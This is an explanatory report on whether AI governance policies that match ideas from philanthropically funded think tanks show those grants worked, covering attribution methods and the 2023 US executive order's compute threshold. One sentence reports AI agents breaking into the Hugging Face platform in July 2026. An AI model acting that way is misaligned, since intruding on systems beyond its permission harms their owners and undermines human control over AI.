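# Policy uptake as a measure of success for funded AI governance advocacy

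## What is policy uptake, and why do funders of AI governance work count it?

Policy uptake occurs when a law, executive order, bill or official guideline includes an idea that funded groups developed or promoted. AI governance means the laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Philanthropic foundations and wealthy donors pay for much of the work on it by funding think tanks, university centres, fellowship programmes and advocacy organisations. The largest of these donors want to lower the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI, such as an engineered pandemic started with a model's help, or a system that its developers can no longer control.

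Several official texts since 2023 contain ideas that such groups had promoted. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on the largest models. The EU AI Act of 2024 set requirements for general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can perform many distinct tasks and be built into many products. California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a narrower one, SB 53. A donor who had funded some of the groups involved could easily see these texts as results of that funding. It is harder to tell whether the funding helped produce them, and funders in this field have unusually little other evidence for judging their grants.

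### The health-charity standard

The field's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began inside GiveWell, an American nonprofit that compares health charities by how much good they do per dollar. People in the field tend to judge grants by the standard of GiveWell's method.

The method starts from an effect that researchers have measured, preferably in randomised trials, where chance decides which villages or households receive a programme. For example, GiveWell's review of a meta-analysis (a pooling of many studies) found that water chlorination cuts deaths from all causes among children under five by 12%, according to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* by Alexander Berger (2025), Coefficient Giving's chief executive. The method then uses the cost per person. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that 10 of every 1,000 young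 children in a district die each year and that treating their water costs $10 per child per year. Treating the water of 1,000 children for a year would then cost $10,000 and avert 1.2 deaths, or about $8,300 per death averted.

GiveWell then adjusts the estimate, because families in the district may use the chlorine less than families in the trials did, and a government or another donor might have paid for it anyway. If each adjustment reduces the effect by a quarter, the estimate falls from 1.2 deaths averted to about 0.7, and the cost of averting one death rises to nearly $15,000. GiveWell also values other benefits, converts everything into a common unit and compares the total with a benchmark. In November 2025 it set its bar for funding at eight times that benchmark.

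None of these inputs exists for a grant to an AI policy group. Researchers can't randomly choose half the world's governments to receive a briefing paper. There is no meaningful cost per person reached, because a memo that one White House official reads may matter more than a report with 10,000 downloads. Without these inputs, there is no estimate to adjust. The question of what would have happened anyway, which is a final correction in the chlorine calculation, is most of what a think tank's donor wants to know. Nor can anyone count the outcome itself, which is a lower probability of an event that has never happened.

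Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, still asked for such estimates, in the form "$10 million to this organisation lowers extinction risk by 0.01 to 0.1%". Michael Dickens replied that anybody could build a rough model, but its author would have to make up the inputs, readers would disagree about them, and small changes would swing the result. He still thought people should do more of this modelling. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had earlier worked at GiveWell, pointed to how fast things change. She understood that one study behind GiveWell's health estimates took eight years, whereas a group that works with one political party may lose most of its expected value in a single election. A commenter from Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, said it does use cost-effectiveness estimates for AI grants. Another commenter guessed that large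 funders gain little by publishing theirs.

Funders went into policy anyway because the possible return is so large. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, reviewed the record in *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, written while Coefficient Giving was still a GiveWell project. One of his examples was the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's campaign against smoking, which cost about $700 million. If the campaign led 10 million people to stop smoking, a figure within the range of the foundation's own evaluation, it cost $70 for each person who quit, which would compare well with GiveWell's best charities. Karnofsky said he had not vetted those figures. He also found that none of the claimed successes was easy to assess and that the largest were generally the hardest, since they rested on decades of diffuse effort by many funders. In that essay he defined "success" as causing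 a policy to change, whether or not the policy did any good. Uptake is a weaker measure because a policy can match a group's idea without the group having caused it.

### Compute thresholds

One idea recurs in nearly all the laws at issue. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For language models a common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (the fragments of text that it trains on). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

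6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", which places extra duties on its developer. The American executive order set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two thresholds. Compute thresholds appeal to regulators because developers can estimate training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do.

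Compute thresholds also make uptake easy to spot, such as when a think tank proposes a reporting duty tied to a number of FLOP and a government then adopts one. But the similarity doesn't show who got the idea from whom, or whether both got it from somebody else.

### From a grant to a lower risk

A donor who says a grant succeeded because a policy passed is making seven linked claims. The table lists them, using a compute threshold as the example.

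| Link | What has to be true | What an outsider can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A donor pays a think tank | The sum and the date, if the donor publishes them |
| Work | The money leads to research or briefings that would not otherwise have happened | Papers, and only rarely meetings |
| Idea | The think tank proposes a duty above a set amount of compute | The proposal |
| Official text | Officials write that duty into an order or law because of the proposal | The text, but seldom the reason for it |
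| Survival | Later governments leave it in force | Repeal or amendment, in time |
| Enforcement | Regulators check and developers comply | Filings and fines, often years later |
| Change in risk | Compliance makes a catastrophe less likely | Nothing directly |

Counting uptake means finding an idea in a funded group's papers and then in an official text. This covers only two rows of the table, and even there it doesn't show that the idea is in the official text because of the group's work.

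The missing rows make a large difference to the arithmetic. Suppose a funder sees a threshold pass into law and gives each of four steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier steps hold: the grant was needed for the work, the work changed the text, the law will survive, and regulators will enforce it. The chance that all four hold is one in sixteen, or about 6%. To estimate the grant's expected effect on risk, the funder must then multiply that figure by the threshold's effect on risk, but nobody knows how large that effect is, and people dispute whether it raises or lowers risk.

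Funders do have a model of the complete chain from grant to policy to outcome. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) opens with the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had funded a task force on proliferation, for which Ash Carter and colleagues wrote a report. Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later said the report had "an astounding effect". Carter and three Senate aides stayed after the meeting to draft the legislation. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,616 warheads.

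Unusually, almost every step in that case is documented, from the grant to the count of warheads. But a footnote to the same essay quotes an account by Carter and William Perry in which the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them. So the foundations may have created the programme, improved it, or brought it forward by some months. This is the best-documented success of its kind, so a phrase in an AI statute that matches advocates' wording leaves much more doubt about what the funding achieved.

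### Who pays, and whom

Most of the money that Coefficient Giving has directed comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose foundation is Good Ventures. Coefficient researches and recommends grants, and Good Ventures or another donor pays them. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that Coefficient was on course to give $2 billion across all its causes in 2026. The AI safety field is small compared with other philanthropic causes. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, roughly twenty times the money for AI safety and security in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for the latter.

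The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research institute that began at Oxford. Open Philanthropy's database lists ten grants to it between 2020 and February 2025, totaling about $13 million. The largest was $3 million in 2023 for general support. One of the smallest, $50,532, paid for a workshop on compute strategy. In April 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on compute and international governance among other things, received a two-year grant of $11,510,081, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*.

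RAND, an American policy research organisation, has received more than either. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* describes a gift of $5.5 million in April 2023 for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. He put it into a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* record gifts of $2.5 million each, in April 2024 and May 2025. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records $6 million for that centre, which brings the total for the five gifts to $27 million. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026),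 from a secondary database, lists a further $10 million in September 2025.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology specialists as fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists grants to the institute of $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund in 2022, and of $7,527,232 from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3,398,603 from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. The last two manage donor-advised funds, which are accounts other people give through, so the filings do not identify the original donors.

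Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also run their own funds. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gave about $1 million to the RAND centre in 2025 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*. Many grantees want less than half of their budget to come from any one source. Coefficient Giving describes the result as an implicit match, in which a dollar from another donor can unlock about a dollar from Good Ventures. This arrangement is sensible for an organisation that needs to look independent, but two donors can each believe that their dollar brought in the other's.

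Most of this money is general support or gifts for a president to spend at his discretion. Funders who give this way have not named the rule they hope to see, so there is no public prediction to compare with the laws later passed.

### What US tax law allows

Funders prefer general support partly for legal reasons. In the United States, a private foundation that spends money on lobbying owes a penalty tax of 20% of the amount, and a much larger one if it fails to correct the expenditure. Lobbying here means trying to influence specific legislation by contacting legislators or urging the public to contact them.

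The rule still allows a foundation to pay for nonpartisan research on the subject of a bill. A foundation may also give general support to a public charity that does some lobbying, as long as it does not earmark the money for that. Public charities may lobby within limits. Social welfare organisations, covered by section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, may lobby freely in pursuit of their purposes, but their donors get no charitable deduction. Some donors therefore use separate entities for advocacy. Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, another digest of tax filings, lists Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, among that fund's recent recipients.

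For tax purposes, "legislation" covers action by legislatures but not executive orders or agency rules. A foundation could therefore lawfully have paid a group to press the White House for a compute threshold in 2023, but it would have faced a penalty for earmarking a grant to lobby California's legislators to pass SB 1047. The same rules probably discourage foundations from claiming credit for new laws, since announcing that a grant got a bill passed would invite questions about what the grant was for.

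### What funders offer as signs of success

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) connects the funder's grants with laws on housing but not on AI. It says that grantees "led the charge" on a rezoning of New York City and on SB 79, a California housing law. The AI entry in the same list of achievements says that the funder "jumpstarted the field" and supported people who went on to do important work in alignment, control and governance. One plausible reason for the difference is that the results of housing reform can be counted. New York's planners expect 80,000 new homes over 15 years, and anyone will eventually be able to check whether they were built.

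The 2025 essay that appealed for more funders has a section on "wins" in AI safety and security, which again mentions no statute. It cites training programmes and their alumni, data on AI trends, and early policy research on hardware and model security at RAND and the Center for a New American Security. The closest example to policy uptake is the adoption of two tests for dangerous capabilities, Cybench and LAB-Bench, by national AI safety institutes, according to the essay. This is better evidence than a resemblance between two texts, because an official body is directly using a grantee's product. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, another 2025 essay, Berger and Oehlsen listed SB 53 among proposals they found valuable, under a heading that said they had funded some but not all of the listed work, but they did not claim credit for the bill.

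Other evidence concerns people and institutions. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* recommends the fellowships partly because every fellow who had finished had stayed in policy or public service. OpenAI brought in outside analysts after AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and one of the two main groups was Redwood Research, a Coefficient grantee. Berger told Smith that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". This explicit claim about what would have happened without funding is more believable than most claims about laws, because Redwood had few other sources of money.

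So funders rarely publish explicit statements that an adopted AI policy proves a grant worked. The 2020 essay could hardly have made one, since it says the team had no concrete list of intermediate goals, partly because the team was unsure which regulations would help. It also suggests that even the work its author admired had improved the odds by a very small amount. The funder, Open Philanthropy, later asked for policy directly, in a call for proposals that sought government policies detailed enough for policymakers to debate and implement. Once a programme pays for such proposals, people are bound to see their implementation, or lack of it, as the programme's result.

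Funders' habit of counting policy uptake is clearest in bad years. In his March 2025 report, Berger called progress on AI policy in 2024 "disappointing", citing the veto of the California bill, the failure of the US Senate's much-discussed AI forums to produce meaningful legislation, and a newly organised lobby against safety rules. He said it was hard to know how much of the opposition was inevitable, and wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped. Still, he counted a year with few laws as a poor year for policy, and readers who accept that measure will be inclined to treat a year with several laws as a good year for the grants.

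## How can one tell whether a funded idea caused a policy?

For a donor, a group caused a policy if officials would not have adopted it without the group's work. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody can observe what officials would have done otherwise. Political scientists who study lobbying instead compare the law with what the group wanted (preference attainment), examine what the people involved say about it (attributed influence), or use records to trace how officials reached their decision (process tracing). With each method, they must consider other explanations for a match between the law and the group's proposal.

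### Other reasons for a match

Suppose a think tank proposes that developers be required to report models above a compute threshold, and a year later a government adopts the requirement. The table lists five explanations under which the think tank may have made no difference, and for each, the evidence we would expect if it were true.

| Explanation | How the match would arise | What investigators should find |
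|---|---|---|
| Officials already held the idea | Civil servants had settled on a reporting duty before they read the paper | Internal drafts or speeches older than the paper |
| Several groups proposed it | Officials heard the same proposal from many sides, and any one source would have been enough | Similar submissions from other groups |
| Companies wanted it | Large developers asked for a duty that they could easily meet | Company letters in favour, and little resistance |
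| An outside event forced it | An accident or a startling new model made ministers act, and they took the nearest proposal | A burst of official activity just after the event, perhaps in other countries too |
| The advocate copied the official draft | The think tank saw or heard of the government's plan and published something similar | A government draft older than the proposal |

American gun laws provide an example of the last row, where the advocate's text came second. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) is an organisation in which companies and mostly Republican state legislators draft model bills for legislators to introduce in their own states. One of these was a "Stand Your Ground" bill, which widens the right to use force in self-defence. Jansa and Garrett (2015) report in *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* that ALEC spread this model after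 Florida had adopted a similar provision in early 2005. Someone who compared the two texts without checking the dates could wrongly conclude that ALEC's model led to Florida's law.

Several explanations can also be true at once. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, treated rival explanations as mutually exclusive, but in a 2019 addendum he endorsed later work by Sherry Zaks on rival explanations that can both be true. For example, companies may have wanted some reporting duty, while the think tank supplied the threshold. The think tank would then have been necessary for the threshold but not for the duty, so an evaluator has to say which one the claim is about.

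### Preference attainment

Preference attainment measures influence by how closely a final policy matches the outcome a group wanted, which researchers usually establish by interview. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, describes several such studies. Mahoney asked a random sample of EU lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently, then recorded whether the groups active on each of the resulting 26 issues had got what they wanted. Dür divided the EU's position in the Doha round of trade talks into 19 aspects and compared them with business demands.

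Researchers can compare what organisations wanted with the policy that resulted even when all the lobbying is secret, and they can apply this method to many cases. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, used data on the positions of more than a thousand organisations and concluded that business was less successful overall than citizen groups. This doesn't establish that citizen groups caused the outcomes they wanted. They may have persuaded officials, or officials may have been inclined to agree with them from the start, and the method can't distinguish between the two. Vannoni, in *Studying Preference Attainment Using Spatial Models*, complained that researchers had settled on this method without discussing what it does and does not show.

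How successful an advocate looks also depends on what would have happened if the law had failed. On an invented scale of rules for AI developers, 0 means no duties and 10 means a licence for every large model. A safety group wants 8, a company wants 2, and the law ends up at 4. If success is measured by distance from the final law, the company looks more successful, because the law is 2 points from its position and 4 from the group's. If the law is instead compared with the outcome without it, which would have been 0, the group looks more successful, because the law brought policy 4 points closer to its position and left it 2 points from the company's, as before. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of success differ depending on whether researchers account for this fallback, called the reversion point.

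Judging influence by how close a group's position is to the result can also underestimate it. Dür cites a study of the negotiations over the 1992 climate convention that compared participants in pairs by whose position was nearer to the result. It rated the United States as much less influential than the EU or Japan, and only slightly more influential than the oil-exporting countries. He suspects that the method underrates anyone with an extreme position, however far they moved the outcome. A group that only prevents a worse law will also score badly. On balance, though, Dür expects preference attainment to overestimate influence. The table suggests why, since a think tank that made no difference would still get a perfect score under each of its five explanations.

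### Model bills and copied text

Researchers can compare a policy with a group's proposal much more precisely when the group has published a full draft, because they can search the policy for the draft's wording. US state legislatures are the best place to do this because they consider huge numbers of bills and receive model bills from groups across the political spectrum.

In the largest exercise, journalists at USA TODAY and the *Arizona Republic* collected more than 2,100 model bills and nearly a million pieces of legislation, mostly from 2010 to October 2018. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *About this report*, a program reduced words to their roots and looked for strings of at least six words that a bill and a model shared. It scored each pair out of 100, based on the length of the longest shared string and the number of shorter ones. The reporters counted only scores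 of 80 or more. USA TODAY announced through Business Wire that 10,000 bills were almost entirely copied from models and that more than 2,100 of them had become law.

In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin started with nearly 1,000 leaked proposals by one business lobbying group. They trained a program to recognise state bills that shared the proposals' concepts or wording, and ran it on all state legislation from 1995 to 2013. They estimated that legislators derived 10,370 bills and 1,573 enacted laws from the proposals.

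Jansa and Garrett compared the wording of state laws on self-defence and on insurance coverage for abortion. They used cosine similarity, which scores how similar the words in two texts are from 0 to 1. Oklahoma's 2011 self-defence law scored 0.948 against ALEC's model bill and repeated whole passages word for word. When the researchers linked each law to the text it most resembled, an interest group's model bill was the most central text on both subjects. But ALEC's model bill followed Florida's law, so some of Oklahoma's wording could have come from Florida, with or without ALEC's help.

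*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) compared the text of two model bills with 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. One model bill was associated with the software company Workday, and the other came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 was very similar to the Lawyers' Committee's model bill, and a handful of other bills resembled it each year. Bills similar to the Workday model bill became much rarer in 2025.

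This work is good at showing where a law's wording came from, but much less informative about whether the state would have passed a similar law anyway. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, Hertel-Fernandez (2014) combined ALEC's internal list of 231 state enactments in 1995 with a survey of legislators. His statistical model predicted about 14 ALEC laws where legislators spent the least time on policy and about two where they spent the most. Conservative states also enacted more ALEC laws. The result on time suggests that ALEC mattered, since busy legislators with few staff needed somebody to write their bills. The result on ideology suggests that it mattered less, because conservative legislators probably wanted such laws already. Hertel-Fernandez says that the documents do not solve the problem of identifying companies' effect on policy.

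Text matching also works poorly for compute thresholds, because a threshold is only a number and a few words. The newspapers' program would have missed any legislator who took an idea but reworded it. An evaluator of AI grants therefore has to compare ideas. A shared idea is weaker evidence of influence than shared text, because two people are far more likely to come up with the same idea independently than to write the same paragraph.

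### Asking insiders, and why their answers are biased

Attributed influence is the influence that people say a group had. Researchers measure it by asking the group itself, its rivals and allies, or outside experts, usually in a survey. This is comparatively cheap, and the answers can cover influence that public documents don't record, such as a private call or help getting an official appointed.

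The answers measure perceptions, however, and the perceptions conflict. Dür reports that in European trade policy, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complain that they are weak and the other side is powerful. Experts may rely on a few famous cases, or repeat the common belief that large companies get their way. If they have read the academic literature, their answers may reproduce its errors.

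Advocates have an obvious reason to exaggerate their influence. Hertel-Fernandez quotes an ALEC newsletter that listed the group's legislative successes and told corporate members that "nowhere else can you get a return that high". Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt observed in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011 that many groups will claim to be the decisive force behind any legislative achievement. Donors encourage this. Morariu and Brennan (2009), in *Effective Advocacy Evaluation*, quote a consultant who said that many grantees panic when funders mention evaluation, because they take it to mean "policy win". Only 25% of the 211 advocacy organisations in their survey had ever evaluated their advocacy, and 17% had worked with an outside evaluator. So most groups that claim a win are relying on their own impression of what happened.

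Advocacy groups are unlikely to advertise their failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 groups publish five proposals each and none has any influence. If officials independently adopt something similar to one proposal in 20, the groups will have ten matches to announce. A donor who reads the announcements will see ten apparent successes and hear nothing about the other 190 proposals.

Dür notes that a group may instead play down its influence so that opponents don't organise against it. Officials also like to insist that nobody outside government influenced them. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that as a state legislator he took ideas home from ALEC meetings and would "disguise them a little bit" before claiming them as his own. Opponents have a reason to exaggerate a group's influence, because a story about a powerful hidden lobby can turn the public against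 a law. Their accounts may therefore agree with the group's own fundraising material without confirming it.

An evaluator can partly correct for bias in people's accounts by asking what each speaker stands to gain. An official who admits to using an outside draft is more believable than an advocate who claims to have written it, because the official gives up some credit by saying so.

### Process tracing

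Process tracing tests a causal claim about one case by looking for the traces that each rival explanation should have left. In a study of lobbying, investigators establish what the group wanted, whom it met, how officials responded and when the text changed. They use documents, press reports and interviews, and check them against each other where they can. Collier, building on work by Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett, describes four tests of the evidence, which differ in whether a claim must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to establish it.

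A **straw in the wind** makes a claim slightly more or less likely but doesn't settle it. Maria Green Cowles argued that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of business leaders, helped bring about the Single European Act of the 1980s. According to Dür's summary, part of her evidence was that the group's activity coincided with the revival of European integration. That timing fits her claim, but it would also fit if governments had begun to move first and the industrialists had then joined them. Her other evidence included the group's access to the main decision-makers.

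A **hoop test** is one that a claim must pass to survive. Passing proves little, so these tests are useful mainly for ruling out bad explanations. Dates are often the easiest thing to check, since a proposal can't have caused a law that came before it. The claim that ALEC's model bill produced Florida's self-defence law fails this test because the model bill came afterwards. The same claim about Oklahoma's 2011 law passes, but so would a claim that Oklahoma copied Florida.

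A **smoking gun** is evidence that strongly supports a claim if found, but whose absence only weakens the claim. Ash Carter's part in drafting the Nunn-Lugar Act is a smoking gun for the claim that his foundation-funded task force shaped the Act's text. If he had taken no part, the task force might still have shaped the text through its report. His role is much weaker evidence that there would have been no law without the task force, since the senators may already have had a similar plan.

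A **doubly decisive** test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. For example, the claim that a think tank caused an agency to adopt a compute threshold would pass this test if the agency's complete files contained a memo rejecting the threshold, then a note of a meeting with the think tank, then a second memo adopting the threshold and giving the think tank's argument as the only reason. The files would also have to show that no company, other group or official had asked for the threshold. BetterEvaluation, a website for professional evaluators, warns that such evidence is rarely available.

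Dür thinks that process tracing tends to underestimate influence, which is the opposite bias from preference attainment. Much lobbying takes place in private, and an investigator who finds no record of a meeting may wrongly conclude that there was none. Groups can also have influence while doing very little. The European Commission probably considers how farm lobbies will react before it proposes any agricultural reform, so farmers may get the policy they want without campaigning.

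Even with good records, investigators can disagree about what counts as influence. Dür describes a case study of an oil companies' forum that opposed a European compensation fund for oil spills. No fund was created, and decisions moved to the international level, as the forum had wanted. The case study's author still judged the forum not particularly influential, because it had influenced only technical questions. Dür objects that a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential. The same disagreement could arise over a think tank that persuaded officials to raise or lower a compute threshold by a factor of ten.

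Writers on advocacy disagree about how far evaluators can overcome these problems. Teles and Schmitt consider it almost impossible to evaluate a single advocacy project, and think funders should judge the organisations instead. Jackson (2014), in *Evaluation of public policy advocacy*, argues that the task is no harder than evaluating other development work. He describes a five-year evaluation of business advocacy in Tanzania that used interviews and surveys while the programme was running. This would avoid some failures of memory and could show whether advocates had become more skilful, but it would not show what the Tanzanian government would have done without them.

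### How often advocacy changes anything

Before weighing the evidence in a particular case, an evaluator needs some idea of how often advocacy works. In the best-known American study, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues asked randomly chosen lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently, which gave them a sample of 98 issues. This method can pick up obscure or hopeless issues, whereas case studies usually concern famous fights. The researchers then identified who was lobbying on each issue, what they wanted and what resources they had. Dür reports that the study found a group's money to be a weak predictor of success, and business to be only slightly more successful than others. The size of a grant is therefore a poor reason to assume that it worked.

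Model bills allow a rough count of successes. ALEC claimed that legislators introduced 826 bills based on its proposals in 2009 and that 115 of them (14%) became law. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's totals for 1995 to 2013 give a rate of 15%, and the copied bills that the newspapers identified give about 21%. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin also put ALEC's share at about 0.8% of all bills introduced and 0.7% of all bills enacted. Those rounded shares imply that roughly 17% of all bills became law, so ALEC's proposals passed about as often as other bills.

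These figures also leave out every proposal that no legislator picked up. Teles and Schmitt think the typical campaign looks like the American effort to cap carbon emissions. That effort lasted more than a decade and had a former vice president, an Oscar-winning film and many large businesses behind it, but its bill never reached the Senate floor. They say even the campaigns with the most resources usually fall short of their more modest goals, although they offer no count.

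### Turning the evidence into a probability

None of these rates is quite the one a donor needs, which is how often a law that matches a group's proposal would not exist without the group. An evaluator has to start with a judgement and then adjust it. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, points out that the four tests already draw informally on Bayesian logic. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Its simplest form uses odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

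new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

All the numbers in the following example are invented. A think tank has proposed a compute threshold, and a government has adopted one. Before comparing the texts, an evaluator gives a 10% chance that the think tank was necessary, so the odds are 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11. The texts turn out to match. The evaluator thinks a match 90% likely if the group was necessary, and 50% likely if it was not, because others were proposing similar thresholds. The new odds are

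0.11 × (0.9 ÷ 0.5) = 0.20,

which is a probability of 0.20 ÷ 1.20, or about 17%. The match has added only seven percentage points, because it was quite likely to occur anyway.

Then a document emerges showing that the group wrote the first draft. The evaluator judges that investigators would find such a document in 40% of cases where the group was necessary and 5% of cases where it was not, so the document is eight times as likely if the group was necessary. The odds that the group was necessary rise to 0.20 × 8 = 1.6, which is a probability of 1.6 ÷ 2.6, or about 62%.

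If a thorough search had found no such document, that would have multiplied the odds by 0.60 ÷ 0.95 and lowered the probability from 17% to about 11%. Finding a smoking gun raises the probability much more than failing to find one lowers it. If the government's files were closed, so that nobody was likely to find the document whether or not the idea caused the policy, failing to find it would have barely changed the probability.

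The result depends heavily on its inputs. With the same evidence, an evaluator who started at 2% would finish at about 23%, and one who started at 30% would finish at about 86%. The factor of eight may also be too high. Officials who have already decided on a threshold may ask a trusted think tank to write it up. If that is common, the document might be only three times as likely when the group was necessary as when it was not, and the result would be about 38%. The evaluator must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. A group that writes the first draft will usually produce a close match, so the factor of eight has to come from comparing cases in which the texts already match.

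Evaluators can estimate the probability that a group was necessary for a policy, but they use other measures to divide credit among several groups, such as Shapley values, or to value a law that would have come later anyway, such as the number of years it was brought forward. Reports that RAND helped draft the 2023 executive order could change the probability estimate much more than the order's resemblance to any think tank's paper.

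## Did funded groups put the compute threshold into the 2023 US executive order?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It was more than 100 pages long and covered subjects from algorithmic discrimination to immigration for AI specialists, but its compute threshold is in one short part, section 4.2. RAND staff helped the White House with the order in the same year that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave RAND millions of dollars. At first glance, the funding appears to have led to a legal requirement.

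### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce, within 90 days, to impose reporting duties on companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed that they intended to. These were broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control.

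Companies had to tell the government what training they were doing or planning and how they protected it from attackers. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and how these were protected, along with the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, written the day after the signing, described this as a requirement to run such tests, but the order only required companies to report results. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that this still put strong pressure on companies to test, because a company with no results to report would look irresponsible.

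The Secretary of Commerce was to decide which models and computing clusters these duties covered. Until then, the order applied default figures:

| What the company had | Default figure for reporting |
|---|---|
| A model of any kind | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in a single data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second |

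A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. The order also required the Secretary to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models, and the default test for a large model again included the 10^26 figure.

The White House based its legal authority over developers on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that earlier presidents had used the act for tangible supply and production crises, and that Biden had no authority to use it to regulate AI. In practice, the act let the White House demand information without waiting for Congress, while a licensing system would probably have needed legislation.

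### Proposals before the order

RAND's president, Jason Matheny, testified to a Senate committee on 8 March 2023 that companies outside the usual national security frameworks were driving AI, and that most of the expertise needed to assess it was in the private sector (Matheny 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*). Reporting requirements would be one way to address that problem, although officials could have identified it without RAND.

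A fuller set of proposals came from Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic. *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), published on 17 April, included five ideas that have a counterpart in section 4.2 of the order. Muehlhauser stressed that the opinions were his own, but the list is still the closest thing to an advance public statement of what the funder hoped to see.

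| Muehlhauser's idea, April 2023 | Section 4.2, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Control exports of models trained above a compute budget, such as what $1 billion buys | Reports on models above 10^26 operations, with no export control |
| Track advanced chips and license big clusters | Reports on big clusters, with no licence |
| Track frontier models and license their development | Reports on training plans, with no licence |
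| Require extra-stringent information security | Reports on whatever security the company has |
| Require safety tests, some of them by an independent auditor | Reports on test results, with no auditor |

In every row, the order has a weaker version of the idea. Section 4.2 also omits several of his other proposals, such as security features built into chips, clearer liability for developers, and a way to shut down a data centre in an emergency. His compute threshold was in dollars and served a different purpose from the order's. $1 billion would have bought roughly 10^27 operations, ten times the order's figure, according to a cost estimate from later in 2023.

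Muehlhauser added that none of the ideas was original to him and that experts had begun drafting details for most of them. One of those drafts may already have been circulating. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico in October 2023, reported that the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott had emailed a detailed licensing proposal on 19 April to members of the Omidyar Network, another philanthropic group. Alstott wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He called it "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the document had not been final.

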